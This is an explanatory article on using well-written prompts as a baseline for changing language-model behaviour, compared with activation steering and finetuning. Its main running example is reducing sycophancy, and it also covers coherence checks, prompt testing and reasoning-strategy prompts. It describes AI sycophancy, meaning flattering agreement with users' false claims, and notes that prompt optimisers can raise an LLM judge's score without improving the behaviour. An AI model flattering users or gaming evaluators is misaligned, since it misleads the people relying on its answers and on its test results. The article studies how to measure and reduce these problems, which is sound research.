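# Prompting as a baseline for changing model behaviour without losing coherence

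## What a prompting baseline is and what it is compared with

A prompting baseline is the result of using a well-written prompt to make a language model behave in a particular way. Researchers can also train the model further or alter the numbers it computes while it writes. Anyone who proposes one of these other methods has to compare it with the baseline, because a prompt is usually the easiest thing to try.

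The target behaviour is the trait, style, topic or way of reasoning that a developer wants from a model. For example, language models are prone to sycophancy, which means agreeing with a user's opinion whether or not it is correct. A developer may therefore prefer a sceptical model that questions what users tell it. To get one, the developer can write an instruction, put examples in the prompt, finetune the model, or steer its activations.

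### Four ways to make a model sceptical

A model represents text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At each step, it computes a probability for every possible next token, and the program running the model picks one and adds it to the end of the sequence. The prompt is the text the model starts from. In chat products, it usually consists of a system prompt, in which the developer describes how the model should behave throughout the conversation, followed by the user's message.

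The system prompt is the obvious place for an instruction. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026), a study of how users rate sycophantic assistants, includes a system prompt meant to make an assistant objective. It tells the model to "push back directly when the user states something incorrect or reasons poorly", not to count a more forceful repetition of a claim as new evidence, and to flag flawed assumptions without being asked.

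Instructions of this sort do not always work. In *Faithfulness vs. Safety*, Mo, Venkatayogi and colleagues (2026) gave nine models medical questions and clinical trial reports, but swapped the real treatment for something absurd or poisonous, such as a bowling ball or mustard gas. A prompt encouraging scepticism made the models answer "Uncertain" more often, but even then the swap raised the share of "Uncertain" answers by less than 13 percentage points on average in every model. A prompt casting the model as an experienced clinician made no difference. A better prompt might have done more, which is a reason not to use the first prompt that comes to mind as the baseline.

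A prompt can also contain worked examples. In few-shot prompting, the developer places a few of these before the real question. To encourage scepticism, the examples would be short exchanges in which a user insists on something false and the assistant keeps disagreeing.

Finetuning changes the model itself. A model's weights are numbers, often billions of them, that are set during training and stay fixed while the model is in use. Supervised finetuning resumes training on a labelled dataset. Google Cloud's Gemini documentation describes it as adjusting the weights to reduce the difference between the model's predictions and the labels. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a variant that needs less computing power, leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones.

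Activation steering changes a model's activations and leaves its weights unchanged. The model passes every token through a stack of layers, and at each layer the token has an activation, which is a list of numbers (4,096 of them in a typical model with seven billion weights). Each layer adds to this list twice, first with information from the activations of earlier tokens and then with the result of a further computation on the token alone. The last layer's activation determines the probabilities for the next token. In *One Token Can Be Enough*, Zhu and Zhu (2026) describe prompting as adding new tokens with their own activations, and steering as modifying activations that are already there.

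In its basic form the modification is a single addition:

new activation = old activation + strength × vector

or, in symbols, h′ = h + αv. The steering vector v is a list of numbers as long as the activation, and the steering strength α says how far to push. A negative strength pushes the opposite way. Both v and α stay constant while the model writes.

Kelkar, Kakaria and colleagues (2026), in *Playing Devil's Advocate*, did this with a vector for the role of "Skeptic". They scaled it to length one and added it at a middle layer of two open-weight models, with a strength of 2,000 in Gemma 2 27B and 200 in Qwen 3 32B, whose activations are smaller. They tested the models on 300 questions in which the user states an opinion and the model chooses between two answers, one of them the user's. Without steering, Gemma chose the user's answer 59.7% of the time and Qwen 84%. The Skeptic vector lowered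 those rates by 9.6 and 18.1 percentage points.

Steering also changed the tone. When a user posing as John Locke asked Gemma to assess his empiricism, the unsteered model replied that "it's an honor to converse with such an influential mind". With the vector added, it wrote, "I must respectfully disagree with your complete dismissal of innate knowledge."

### Where a steering vector comes from

The usual recipe is the difference in means. Collect examples that show the behaviour and examples that do not, run the model on all of them, record the activations at one layer, and average each group. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, a benchmark for methods of controlling language models, write the result as

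v = (mean activation with the behaviour) − (mean activation without it)

Suppose an activation had only two numbers, averaging (3, 1) for sceptical answers and (1, 1) for other answers. The vector would be the difference, (2, 0). Adding it at strength 0.5 would turn an activation of (1, 4) into (2, 4), changing only the number on which the two groups differ.

Im and Li (2025), in *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods*, give a mathematical reason for choosing this vector over others. They consider pairs of examples that contain the same question with and without the behaviour. Of all the constant vectors that could be added to the "without" activations, the mean of the differences brings them closest to their "with" partners, measured by average squared distance. On a seven-billion-weight Llama model, this vector also produced the target answer more often than three rival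 constructions for each of seven behaviours. The mathematical guarantee covers only the average over the dataset, so a poor set of examples gives a poor vector, and individual questions may respond badly even to a good one.

A common version of the recipe is contrastive activation addition (CAA). Kelkar and colleagues built a CAA vector for sycophancy from about 2,000 pairs of answers to two-option questions, with one sycophantic and one honest answer in each pair. The vector points towards sycophancy, so they applied it with a negative strength to reduce sycophancy.

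Their Skeptic vector instead comes from a library of 275 roles that Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) made for *The Assistant Axis*. For each role, they had a model write five system prompts telling another model to play it, and combined these with 240 questions to get 1,200 responses. An LLM judge, meaning a language model that scores another model's output against a written rubric, rated how fully each response played the role. Lu and colleagues discarded the responses that did not play it and averaged the activations of the rest. Kelkar and colleagues then subtracted the average for the model's default assistant persona. The Skeptic vector is therefore itself a product of prompting, as are persona vectors, a related technique for character traits. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a plain description of the trait is enough to start making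 one.

Steering vectors can also come from a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network trained to reconstruct a model's activations from a large set of features, only a few of which are active at a time. An automatic pipeline then labels each feature in ordinary language. To steer with a feature, a researcher adds its direction to the activation, as in the equation above.

### Why a baseline is needed

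Kelkar and colleagues ran 24 conditions on each model. Eleven were vectors with a purpose, three were remainders derived from such vectors, ten were random vectors, and none was a prompt. On average, vectors for three critical roles achieved 68% of the effect of the purpose-built CAA vector on Gemma and 98% on Qwen. This is useful to a developer who already wants to steer, but it doesn't show whether steering is worthwhile, since a system prompt telling the model to be a sceptic might have done as much. The sceptic vector was itself produced from prompts of that kind.

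The random vectors are a useful control for whether adding any vector of the same size would have the same effect. On Qwen, they had part of the effect, lowering the preference for the flattering answer, in log-probability, by 0.76 on average, against 1.82 for Skeptic. They don't test whether a simpler method, such as prompting, would work as well.

Where researchers do include prompts, the gap can vanish. Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *PCA-guided Activation Scaling for Monotonic Bidirectional Control over LLM Sycophancy*, compared ways of reducing sycophancy on three models and three datasets, taking the largest reduction that each method reached in each case. Few-shot prompting cut the share of sycophantic answers by 13.4 points on average and CAA by 13.2. On those numbers CAA has shown little, because a few examples in the prompt do the same without anyone touching the model's internals.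 (The steering method that Chen and colleagues themselves propose managed 15.4.)

Steering takes few resources to run, as its advocates often point out, but it saves little compared with prompting. *On representation steering* (2025), a blog post by *AxBench*'s first author, Zhengxuan Wu, compares the two. With 4,096 tokens of context, a 100-token steering prompt takes up about 2.5% of the memory that holds the context and adds well under 0.1% to the computation for each new token. A steering vector needs only about 0.02% of that memory, but somebody still has to extract the vector, choose a layer and tune the strength. Wu advises readers to "always start with a simple (i.e., prompting) baseline".

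Prompting often wins such comparisons, as it did against every other method in *AxBench*, but not always. In *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* (2026), sycophancy rates in two test settings were 40.7% and 37.5% with a system prompt telling the model to stay truthful. Steering the attention heads, the parts of a layer that gather information from earlier tokens, lowered them to 34.4% and 25.0%. This is evidence for steering, though such a short instruction is a weak baseline. *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) also shows that SAE features can come close to LoRA on *AxBench* when researchers select and label them more carefully than the original benchmark did.

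### Did the behaviour change, and did the text survive?

Every comparison has to measure both whether the target behaviour appeared and whether the text stayed coherent, meaning intelligible, connected and responsive to the question. Text can be coherent in this sense and still be false.

Another vector from Kelkar and colleagues shows why the first question is not enough. When they steered Qwen towards the role of "Pacifist" at a strength of 500, its output collapsed into repeating "the truth that is the truth". On a two-option question, a model in that state picks the flattering answer about half the time, by chance, whereas unsteered Qwen picks it 84% of the time. The agreement score alone would therefore show a fall of about 34 points, well beyond the 20.9 points that CAA achieved while the model stayed coherent. Kelkar and colleagues flag such cases and left this one out of their main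 results, but a study without that check could have reported it as the best vector.

Coherence alone can also mislead. Unsteered Gemma's reply to "Locke" is fluent, courteous and on topic, but it is the flattery that the developer wanted to remove. The steered reply needs checking too, because only its phrasing became more sceptical, while the model's recorded choice between the two answers on that item did not change.

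Other steering vectors can cause similar damage. In *VERS* (2026), steering a reasoning model towards more doubt caused 55% of outputs to reach the length limit in one setting at full strength, compared with 0.75% without steering. In *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025), steering matched or exceeded prompting on personality traits, but its coherence averaged 49.3 across all trials, compared with about 88 for prompting. Automatic checks of the behaviour can miss this problem. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) gives an example of an over-steered answer that passes the check on its instruction even though its meaning is distorted. Some evaluations don't assess coherence at all, including one cited in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) that covers 17 safety datasets.

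### What each method requires, and what its advocates claim

Finetuning and activation steering are white-box interventions, meaning that they need access to the model's weights or activations, while prompting only requires sending the model text. *From Weights to Activations* (Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues, 2026) argues that steering should be considered alongside the older methods, and sorts the methods by what they alter. The table below largely follows that account.

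| Method | What it alters | What it requires | What advocates claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting, with or without examples | The input | Access to the model's text interface | Works at once, needs no training, easy to undo |
| Finetuning | The weights | The weights or a vendor's tuning service, a dataset, a training run | A lasting change that carries over to new inputs |
| Activation steering | The activations during generation | Access to activations, a vector, a choice of layer and strength | Adjustable, local, reversible, leaves the weights untouched |

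Outsiders cannot use activation steering on closed models, which they reach only through the vendor's interface. They can finetune these models only where the vendor offers it, as Google does for some Gemini models. OpenAI closed self-serve finetuning to new customers in May 2026 and will stop existing customers from creating new jobs on 6 January 2027, which leaves most users of its models with only the prompt. This limited access is also why head-to-head comparisons run on open-weight models, often small ones. *AxBench* and the much broader *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) both used versions of Gemma 2 with two and nine billion weights. Outsiders mostly cannot test how well prompts do against steering in the largest current models.

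The most important advantage claimed for steering is adjustability. Yang and colleagues point out that prompting has no explicit mechanism for adjusting a behaviour by degrees, whereas steering has a numerical strength that anyone can change. Ostermann and colleagues add that prompts are sensitive to phrasing and to the order of examples. Both criticisms are fair, but changing the steering strength does not always change the behaviour predictably. Chen and colleagues measured how consistently each method's setting moved sycophancy and honesty in the intended direction, on a scale where +1 is perfect order and 0 is none. CAA scored −0.12 and few-shot prompting +0.46. Chen and colleagues' own method, which rescales activations instead of adding a constant vector, reached +0.92. Reliable adjustment therefore seems possible, but the basic equation does not guarantee it.

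## Writing a prompt for a target behaviour

A prompt for a target behaviour can be one sentence or several hundred words. The writer has to decide how to describe the behaviour, whether to add examples, where to put the text, and which instruction takes priority when two conflict. The writer then has to test the prompt, because it is hard to tell by reading how much a change in wording will affect the model's behaviour.

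### Name the behaviour or describe it

The shortest prompt names the behaviour ("be sceptical") and leaves the model to infer what that involves. A longer one describes what the model should do. Many prompts do both. In *More Than Just Style* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of how personality affects models' decisions, one prompt begins with a sentence that names a preference and then describes it: "Use an MBTI Feeling (F) preference: Make decisions using empathy and personal values." MBTI is the Myers-Briggs Type Indicator, a personality test that, among other things, contrasts Thinking with Feeling.

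Naming a style in a prompt seems to add little once the prompt fully describes it. *PersonaFactory* (Doan, Yukhymenko and Schlag, 2026), a system for generating training conversations, uses 12 response styles for an assistant, each with a free-text description and settings for eight features, such as warmth, density and jargon. In a pilot with 1,000 conversations, an LLM judge recognised the intended style in 66.4% of replies when the prompt included the style's name and 68.8% when it did not, a difference within noise. Names also carried a small risk, since in 52 of the released conversations a reply mentioned the name of its own style. The pilot doesn't show how well a name works without a description.

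The description matters much more. In another experiment, Doan and colleagues had a model rewrite users' messages in the voice of an invented person while keeping the request the same. They tested four versions of the person's profile on 800 messages. Two of the versions used the formats of the earlier persona datasets PersonaHub and SynthPAI.

| Profile in the prompt | Words | Style adopted | Request kept |
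|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 3.1% | 99.8% |
| Short biography, nothing on writing style (PersonaHub format) | 13 | 5.5% | 99.8% |
| Biography and a description of writing style (SynthPAI format) | 83 | 43.5% | 98.0% |
| Detailed background and typing habits (PersonaFactory) | 280 | 69.2% | 96.1% |

Telling the model how the person writes had a large effect, while telling it who the person is had almost none. However, the extra detail also made the model change the request slightly more often.

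Doan and colleagues also compared a list of separate settings (capitalisation, punctuation, abbreviations and so on) with one or two sentences of prose. A judge preferred the rewrites made from the list in 60% of pairs and those made from the prose in 33%. They attribute the difference to the format. But in a further test, where the list and the prose were matched for content and length, the two did about equally well on style, though the rewrites made from the list preserved the request more often and read more naturally. So a list is a sensible default, mostly because it makes the writer fill in details that a sentence would leave out.

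More description can also produce caricature, where the model crams every greeting, emoji and bit of slang into one message. Doan and colleagues first tried to prevent this by applying quirks to only a quarter of messages, but this had no consistent effect. They then wrote a limit of two such markers per message into the prompt, which worked. A prompt for scepticism could likewise ask for at most two objections per reply.

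Models also follow some parts of a description better than others. In the same project, rewrites almost always matched the profile's emoji habits but matched its punctuation and capitalisation only moderately well. They lengthened messages for people who write at length but barely shortened them for people who don't. An overall score would hide these differences, so the main features are worth scoring separately.

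### Examples, and prompts written by a model

Writing prompts by hand is impractical when there are hundreds of behaviours. For *AxBench*, Wu and colleagues had GPT-4o mini write a prompt for each concept. The concepts were labels of SAE features, such as "references to rental services and associated equipment". They used a template to ask for a prompt that makes a model include content related to the concept, even if the content doesn't answer the question or seems out of context. They suggested adding examples but left that to GPT-4o mini.

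One of the finished prompts, for positive sentiments and enjoyable experiences, recommends "weaving this concept into your replies, even if it seems unrelated". Its two examples are mentioning the joy of a sunny day when asked about the weather and dwelling on fulfilling teamwork when asked about work. Given this prompt and a question about natural selection, Gemma 2 9B compared evolution to a sculptor revealing beauty, then explained birds' beaks. The LLM judge gave the answer full marks for relevance and fluency but one out of two for the concept.

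The template suits topics better than traits. A model asked for "content related to scepticism" could talk about doubt without doubting anything the user said. When the template is used for a trait, its objective should describe behaviour, for example "check the user's factual claims and correct those that are wrong".

*AxBench* doesn't separate the effect of the examples from that of the instructions, since its template allows both in the same prompt. Examples can be effective without much instruction. In the sycophancy comparison described earlier, few-shot prompting did about as well as a steering vector. It is safest to test the instruction with and without examples, and to use examples that aren't among the test questions.

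Another method, used in research on persona vectors, is to write prompts in opposed pairs, one to elicit the trait and one to suppress it. In *Steer Like the LLM*, Heyman and Vandeputte (2026) adopt parts of the original persona vectors procedure. They start from pairs of prompts that differ only in the target attribute and generate responses from the steered prompt in each pair. They then use one judge to check whether each response shows the attribute and another to check whether it is coherent, so that they can discard failures.

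Opposed pairs of prompts can be used to train a steering method, and they are just as useful for a prompting baseline. For example, if a prompt for scepticism and a prompt for credulity both make replies shorter, the shortness has nothing to do with scepticism.

*PERSONA* (2026) automates the whole procedure by having a language model generate the opposed system prompts, test questions and scoring rubric from a description of a trait. The method still worked when different models wrote the prompts, and even small open models did well. This is encouraging for anyone without access to a top model, but the evidence is indirect because the scores are for steering vectors extracted with the prompts rather than for the prompts themselves. Each vector averages over many responses, so it may hide differences between individual prompts.

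### Where the prompt goes and what outranks what

The prompt has no standard position. Wu and colleagues put it directly before the user's instruction. Liu and colleagues put it before the task and repeated it at every turn of longer interactions. Doan and colleagues put it in the system prompt, which is the natural choice for behaviour that should last through a conversation.

When a prompt for a target behaviour is combined with other instructions, the writer should state an order of priority. The style prompts from *PersonaFactory* put the user's explicit instructions about format, length, tone or language first, rules about content, correctness and safety second, and the style last. They end with the instruction "Never mention the style, a persona, or these instructions."

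This worked for users' instructions. The model followed later requests for a particular format or length 86.4% of the time with a style prompt and 86.1% of the time with no prompt.

Adding a style to the prompt made replies less likely to follow instructions in the system prompt. Doan and colleagues took 200 conversations whose system prompt set a limit that a program could check, such as fewer than 80 words or no Markdown. Without a style, 86% of replies complied. Compliance fell to 58% when the style was placed below the system prompt, and to 66% when the system prompt came last as an explicit override. With 200 conversations, the eight-point difference between the two arrangements could be chance, but the drops of 20 points or more from 86% could not.

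This may be partly because the standard priority list covers only the user's messages, not the system prompt's own limits. Whatever the cause, a developer who adds a behaviour to an existing system prompt should give the existing rules an explicit rank and then check that the model still follows them. Doan and colleagues decided to leave such conversations without a style.

### Choose test questions that require the behaviour

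*More Than Just Style* shows why a personality questionnaire isn't enough to test a personality prompt. Liu and colleagues gave models 46 questions, each with a Thinking answer and a Feeling answer, and compared two-sentence prompts with finetuning on 12,159 pairs of preferred and rejected responses.

Prompting changed the questionnaire answers much more than training did. Qwen2.5 7B gave the Feeling answer 47.8% of the time by default. Training towards Feeling raised this to 56.5%, and the Feeling prompt raised it to 95.7%. Training towards Thinking lowered it to 41.3%, and the Thinking prompt lowered it to 2.2%. The two other models tested with prompts showed the same pattern.

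But the questionnaire is an easy test for a prompt, because the prompt practically supplies the answers. Liu and colleagues also gave the models tasks that didn't ask about personality: interpreting indirect replies, choosing between lotteries, picking a machine to play after seeing a few payouts, recommending films and responding to travel proposals. The table compares two models with no prompt, with the Feeling prompt and with the Thinking prompt.

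| Share of responses (%) | Llama 3.2 3B: none / Feeling / Thinking | Qwen2.5 7B: none / Feeling / Thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Feeling answer on the questionnaire | 63.0 / 93.5 / 8.7 | 47.8 / 95.7 / 2.2 |
| Calls an indirect reply "unclear" | 23.9 / 5.8 / 3.3 | 64.4 / 49.6 / 35.2 |
| Picks the lottery with more variable payoffs | 54.5 / 23.0 / 22.9 | 75.2 / 37.8 / 42.5 |
| Picks the machine with fewer past results | 74.3 / 63.3 / 78.6 | 34.0 / 33.4 / 47.6 |
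| Asks for more information before recommending | 21.0 / 5.9 / 10.1 | 64.7 / 52.9 / 11.8 |
| Accepts the travel proposal | 29.4 / 34.4 / 20.6 | 27.3 / 29.4 / 45.4 |

On Llama, the two prompts produced questionnaire scores 85 points apart but identical lottery choices. Both prompts more than halved the share of risky choices, so the cause must be something they have in common. It could be the MBTI framing or the request to follow the output format exactly. A researcher who ran only the Feeling prompt would probably have concluded that Feeling makes models cautious.

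The prompts made more difference on Qwen, which asked for more information 11.8% of the time with the Thinking prompt and 52.9% of the time with the Feeling prompt. The models' questionnaire scores are nearly the same, so they don't reflect this difference between the models. The questionnaire can confirm that a prompt had some effect, but it is a poor predictor of what the model will then do.

The questionnaire is also a poor guide to which method changes behaviour more. On Llama, training changed the questionnaire results less than prompting did, yet the Feeling-trained model asked for more information 74.8% of the time and the Thinking-trained model 5.9%, a far larger gap than the prompts produced. On Qwen, training hardly changed this behaviour (68.1% for Feeling and 64.7% for Thinking).

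Liu and colleagues conclude that trained tendencies often survive an opposing prompt. In 102 of 138 comparisons, the opposing prompt did not move the trained model's score past the original model's. That count includes cases where no score changed. Each opposing prompt was also only two sentences long, with no sign of tuning, and a prompt that described what to do in the tested situations might have worked better.

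A good test question for a sceptical assistant contains a false claim and asks for help with something that depends on it, rather than asking "Do you question what people tell you?"

### Test several wordings

Researchers usually try many strengths when tuning a steering vector. Prompts deserve the same effort but often don't get it. In *AxBench*, Wu and colleagues tried 14 strengths for each steering vector, chose the best on half of the test instructions and scored it on the other half. They used only one prompt for each concept, without choosing it from several candidates.

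Prompt selection has to happen on the model under study, because models respond very differently to the same text. Doan and colleagues tested four models with identical persona prompts and found that style adoption ranged from about 61% to 96%. Changing the personal attribute in the prompt moved the average by only about two points. The model with the highest adoption kept the original request only 38% of the time, so selecting on adoption alone would be a mistake.

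The final score must come from questions that were not used to select the wording. Suppose ten wordings each produce the behaviour 60% of the time, and a researcher tests each on 50 questions. Each measured score has a standard error of about 7 points. If the errors are independent, the best of the ten will score about 71% on average. The extra 11 points are due to chance, so they will disappear on new questions.

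Software can do the rewriting. *GEPA* (2025) describes a prompt optimiser that learns from written feedback. Its loop runs roughly as follows:

1. Run the current prompt on a few tasks and record what the model did, including its reasoning and any use of tools.
2. Have a language model read the records and explain in words what went wrong.
3. Have it propose a new prompt that deals with the problem.
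4. Test the new prompt.
5. Keep the prompts on the Pareto frontier, meaning those that no other prompt beats across the board. Combine what they do well, and repeat.

The last step keeps any prompt that handles some cases better than all the others, even if it is mediocre overall. For example, one sceptical prompt might be best at catching false statistics and another at resisting a user who insists. The next candidate can combine elements of both.

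GEPA beat MIPROv2, the leading prompt optimiser at the time, by more than 10%, including a 12% gain in accuracy on problems from the 2025 AIME mathematics competition. It also beat a reinforcement learning method that learned from 24,000 attempts. Unlike answers to mathematics problems, a target behaviour can usually be scored only by an LLM judge, so an optimiser could find wordings that raise the judge's score without improving the behaviour. Anyone using an optimiser should include coherence in the score, read a sample of the replies, and ideally use a different judge for the final test.

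### An illustration: from "be sceptical" to a tested prompt

In this invented example, a developer wants an assistant that corrects users' mistakes. She writes 120 questions, each based on a factual claim by the user. Half the claims are false and half are true, so that an assistant can't get a perfect score by disputing everything. She develops the prompt on 60 of the questions and holds out the other 60.

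Her first draft (A) is "Be sceptical." The replies now contain vague warnings that it is always worth checking sources, but they often miss the actual error. Her second draft (B) describes the conduct she wants:

> Before you answer, check any factual claim the user makes. If it is wrong, say so in your first sentence and give the reason.

This catches most of the false claims, but the assistant starts to quibble with true ones. Draft C therefore adds a limit and a priority:

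> If the claim is right, answer the question without commenting on the claim. Follow the user's instructions on format and length, but never leave out a correction to do so.

Draft D adds two examples to the same text, one in which the assistant corrects a false claim and one in which it accepts a true claim.

| Prompt | False claims corrected | True claims disputed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 3% |
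| A: "Be sceptical" | 57% | 10% |
| B: described conduct | 87% | 27% |
| C: with limit and priority | 83% | 7% |
| D: with two examples | 90% | 7% |

She had decided in advance to reject any prompt that made the model dispute more than 10% of true claims or made its replies less coherent. D is the best of the prompts that pass. She runs it once on the 60 questions she had set aside, and the model corrects 80% of the false claims and disputes 10% of the true ones. Those two figures are her prompting baseline, and she should test a steering vector for scepticism on the same 60 questions.

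## Prompting a model to reason in a particular way

A prompt can ask a model to use a particular strategy, deliberate more or less, or reason in a set form. These prompts need careful checking, because a model can use the vocabulary of a strategy without following it, or follow it without getting more answers right.

### Four strategies for logic puzzles

Zhang, Wisniewski and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Strategies in Large Language Models*, wrote prompts for four strategies of deduction. They tested them mainly on TruthQuest, a set of 2,400 puzzles about truth-tellers, who make only true statements, and liars, who make only false ones. In one puzzle, three people speak:

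- A says that if C tells the truth, B is a liar.
- B says that A and C are of different types.
- C says that A tells the truth.

In supposition following, the solver assumes something and looks for a contradiction. If C is a liar, then C's statement is false, so A is also a liar and A's statement is false. But an "if" statement is false only when its condition is true, and the condition here is that C tells the truth, which contradicts the supposition. So C is a truth-teller and so is A, whose statement then implies that B is a liar.

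In chain construction, the solver derives each step from the ones before, without supposing anything. C's statement implies that A and C are of the same type. B says the opposite, so B is a liar. That makes A's statement true, so A is a truth-teller, and therefore C is too.

The compound strategy combines statements into an intermediate conclusion, then combines that with further statements. Concatenation merges two or more statements into one that keeps everything they imply. The strategies overlap, and the chain above could also be classified as compound.

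Zhang and colleagues tried three prompt formats: a definition of the strategy, a definition with sentences to fill in ("Assuming we have a ..."), and a definition with abstract steps. For chain construction, the steps were to identify the logical relationships in each statement, deduce what follows from them, and build a chain to the conclusion. They judged the third format best after reading the outputs for a few random puzzles, so it is a sensible format to try first, but they didn't score the other two.

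To measure adherence, they read 100 answers to each prompt and labelled the strategies in them. They did the same for a prompt that named no strategy. The table gives the percentage of answers in which Phi-4 (14 billion weights) and R1-Distill (a reasoning model with seven billion) used each strategy.

| Strategy | Phi-4: with / without instruction | R1-Distill: with / without instruction |
|---|---|---|
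| Supposition following | 99 / 88 | 81 / 64 |
| Chain construction | 61 / 12 | 53 / 11 |
| Compound | 81 / 12 | 78 / 34 |
| Concatenation | 55 / 17 | 32 / 2 |

A model's adherence rate means little without the rate at which it uses the same strategy without being asked. Phi-4 used supposition following 99% of the time when instructed to, but it did so 88% of the time anyway, so the instruction added only 11 points. Adherence for chain construction was just 61%, but the instruction added 49 points.

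The labels may also overstate how well some of the prompts work. The annotation rules treat "suppose" and "assume" as strong signs of supposition following, and "link" and "concatenate" as strong signs of concatenation. Since the concatenation prompt uses the word "concatenation" several times, a model's response could get that label partly by repeating the prompt's wording.

Accuracy barely changed between prompts. Phi-4 solved 45.1% of the puzzles with supposition following, 49.0% with chain construction, and 47.2% with no strategy specified. R1-Distill did best with no strategy specified, at 63.4%, and scored between 61.4% and 63.0% with the other prompts. All five prompts end with "Let's think step by step", so the experiment compares ways of reasoning and doesn't test whether reasoning helps.

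However, a reasoning prompt can help on easy questions and hurt on hard ones while leaving average accuracy almost unchanged. Zhang and colleagues also tested Phi-4 on ZebraLogic, a set of 1,000 puzzles in which the solver works out from clues who lives in which house and what they own. Overall accuracy again varied little between prompts, from 25.1% to 27.3%. But all four strategy prompts did better than the unguided one on the easy puzzles (62.9% to 65.3%, against 58.6%) and worse on the hard puzzles (9.4% to 12.7%, against 15.1%). Accuracy fell most on puzzles with more than 16 clues. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the limit on output length caused the loss, in which case the strategies themselves may not be the problem. Either way, a developer should check easy and hard questions separately before deciding that a reasoning prompt has no effect.

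### What the 82.9% oracle score measures

Zhang and colleagues argue that choosing the right strategy for each puzzle could greatly improve accuracy. They base this on an "oracle" score, which counts a puzzle as solved if at least one of the four strategy prompts solves it. Phi-4's oracle score on TruthQuest is 82.9%, about 36 points above its score with no strategy.

However, an oracle gets four attempts, and a model that samples its words at random will do better with four attempts than with one even if the prompt never changes. Suppose it has a 47% chance of solving each puzzle and the attempts are independent. The chance of at least one success is then

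1 − (1 − 0.47)⁴ ≈ 0.92

So repeated sampling alone could produce a score of 92%. Real puzzles differ in difficulty, which lowers the figure. If the model always solved 47% of the puzzles and never solved the others, four attempts would still give 47%. The observed 82.9% lies between these extremes, so on its own it doesn't show that the strategies contributed anything. Guessing can also raise the score, because a puzzle with three people has only eight possible answers, and four random guesses would include the right one 41% of the time.

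The right control is the oracle score for four attempts with the unguided prompt. Zhang and colleagues sampled that prompt four times per puzzle to study the model's confidence, but they don't report an overall oracle score for those samples.

Repeated sampling alone can greatly increase the share of problems a model solves at least once. In *Large Language Monkeys* (2024), a model with only 160 million weights solved 0.27% of a set of competition mathematics problems on a single attempt, but 57% at least once in 10,000 attempts. Rewording the question can also help. In *On the Effect of Sampling Diversity in Scaling LLM Inference* (2025), the best of three rewording methods raised the share of programming problems solved within ten attempts by 6.5% to 13.7%, relative to ten attempts at the original wording. Four strategy prompts also differ in wording, so some of their combined advantage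 may come from the varied wording rather than the strategies.

Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?*, come closest to isolating the effect of strategy. They had GPT-5.2 write several approaches to each of 469 mathematics problems and prompted smaller models to follow them. They kept the number of attempts at four and varied how many different approaches those attempts used. The table gives the percentage of problems solved at least once.

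| Model | Four attempts, one approach | Four attempts, two approaches | Four attempts, four approaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 67.2 | 70.4 | 71.9 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 52.3 | 57.5 | 61.5 |
| GPT-4o mini | 73.5 | 77.5 | 79.7 |

Using four approaches instead of one added between 4.7 and 9.2 points. When GPT-4o mini generated the approaches itself, the gain was 2.4 points. The problems also favoured variety, since they were limited to ones that a small model could solve in at least three ways. The tasks differ from Zhang and colleagues' puzzles, so the numbers don't transfer exactly, but they suggest that strategy accounts for a minor part of the 36-point gap.

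An oracle also has to know the right answer. Without it, the simplest way to combine the four answers is a majority vote, which gave Phi-4 54.9% on TruthQuest. Breaking ties by the probability the model gave to each answer raised this to 57.3%. On ZebraLogic, the best method reached 28.3%, one point more than a single unguided answer. Zhang and colleagues mainly compare these votes with the best single prompt, which gets one attempt instead of four. A vote among four unguided answers would be a harder test, and there is reason to expect it to do well. *Rethinking the Role of Prompting Strategies in LLM Test-Time Scaling* (2025) compares prompts as the number of samples grows. A direct question or a plain step-by-step prompt eventually did best in almost 83% of its results.

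### Finding strategies in the model's own reasoning

Zhang and colleagues took their four strategies from earlier work on deduction. A different group, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *The CoT Encyclopedia*, extracted strategies from what models actually write. "CoT" stands for chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out on the way to an answer. The method has five steps:

1. Have a language model read many chains of thought and list the ways in which they differ, each as a pair of opposites such as "top-down" and "bottom-up". Three models' answers on three benchmarks yielded 4,057 such pairs.
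2. Turn each pair into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning.
3. Group pairs with similar embeddings and keep the most central pair of each group. This left six.
4. Have a language model write a rubric for each remaining pair, describing both sides in detail.
5. Have a language model classify every chain of thought under each rubric and write a summary of the result.

The six dimensions include whether the reasoning is broad or focused, develops ideas in sequence or in parallel, and clarifies points immediately or over several passes. For each pattern in each dimension, the group calculated how often answers that used it were correct, then told the models to use the patterns with the highest rates. Accuracy on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, rose from 72.7% to 79.1%.

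The group measured this gain by giving the new instructions only on questions that the models had first got wrong. The correct answers stayed in the total, so the instructions could not lower the score, and a second attempt will fix some errors whatever the prompt contains. The useful comparison is therefore with second attempts that had other instructions or none. The group ran these comparisons on five benchmarks, two of which test safety, and reported the range across them.

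| Instruction on the second attempt | Wrong or unsafe answers fixed, lowest to highest benchmark |
|---|---|
| None | 10.1–46.7% |
| Patterns with poor success rates | 11.5–37.8% |
| Random patterns | 12.5–46.8% |
| Best patterns for the benchmark | 14.3–64.2% |
| Best patterns predicted for each question | 17.5–68.5% |

The best patterns fixed less than two percentage points more answers than random patterns on one benchmark (14.3% against at least 12.5%), but at least 17 points more on another (64.2% against at most 46.8%). The differences were especially large on the two safety benchmarks, where the patterns include "preventive" against "risk-engaging" and "moral" against "technical". Telling a model to reason preventively about a dangerous request is close to telling it to refuse, so the instruction is useful as a safety prompt but is weaker evidence that changing strategy makes a model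 better at solving problems.

The success rates may also reflect how easy the questions were. Immediate clarification, for example, was associated with correct answers, but a model may clarify a point immediately because the question is easy, and telling it to do the same on a hard question may not help. A developer who wants to use the method should give the instruction on all the test questions, including those the model already answers correctly, and compare the results with those from random patterns.

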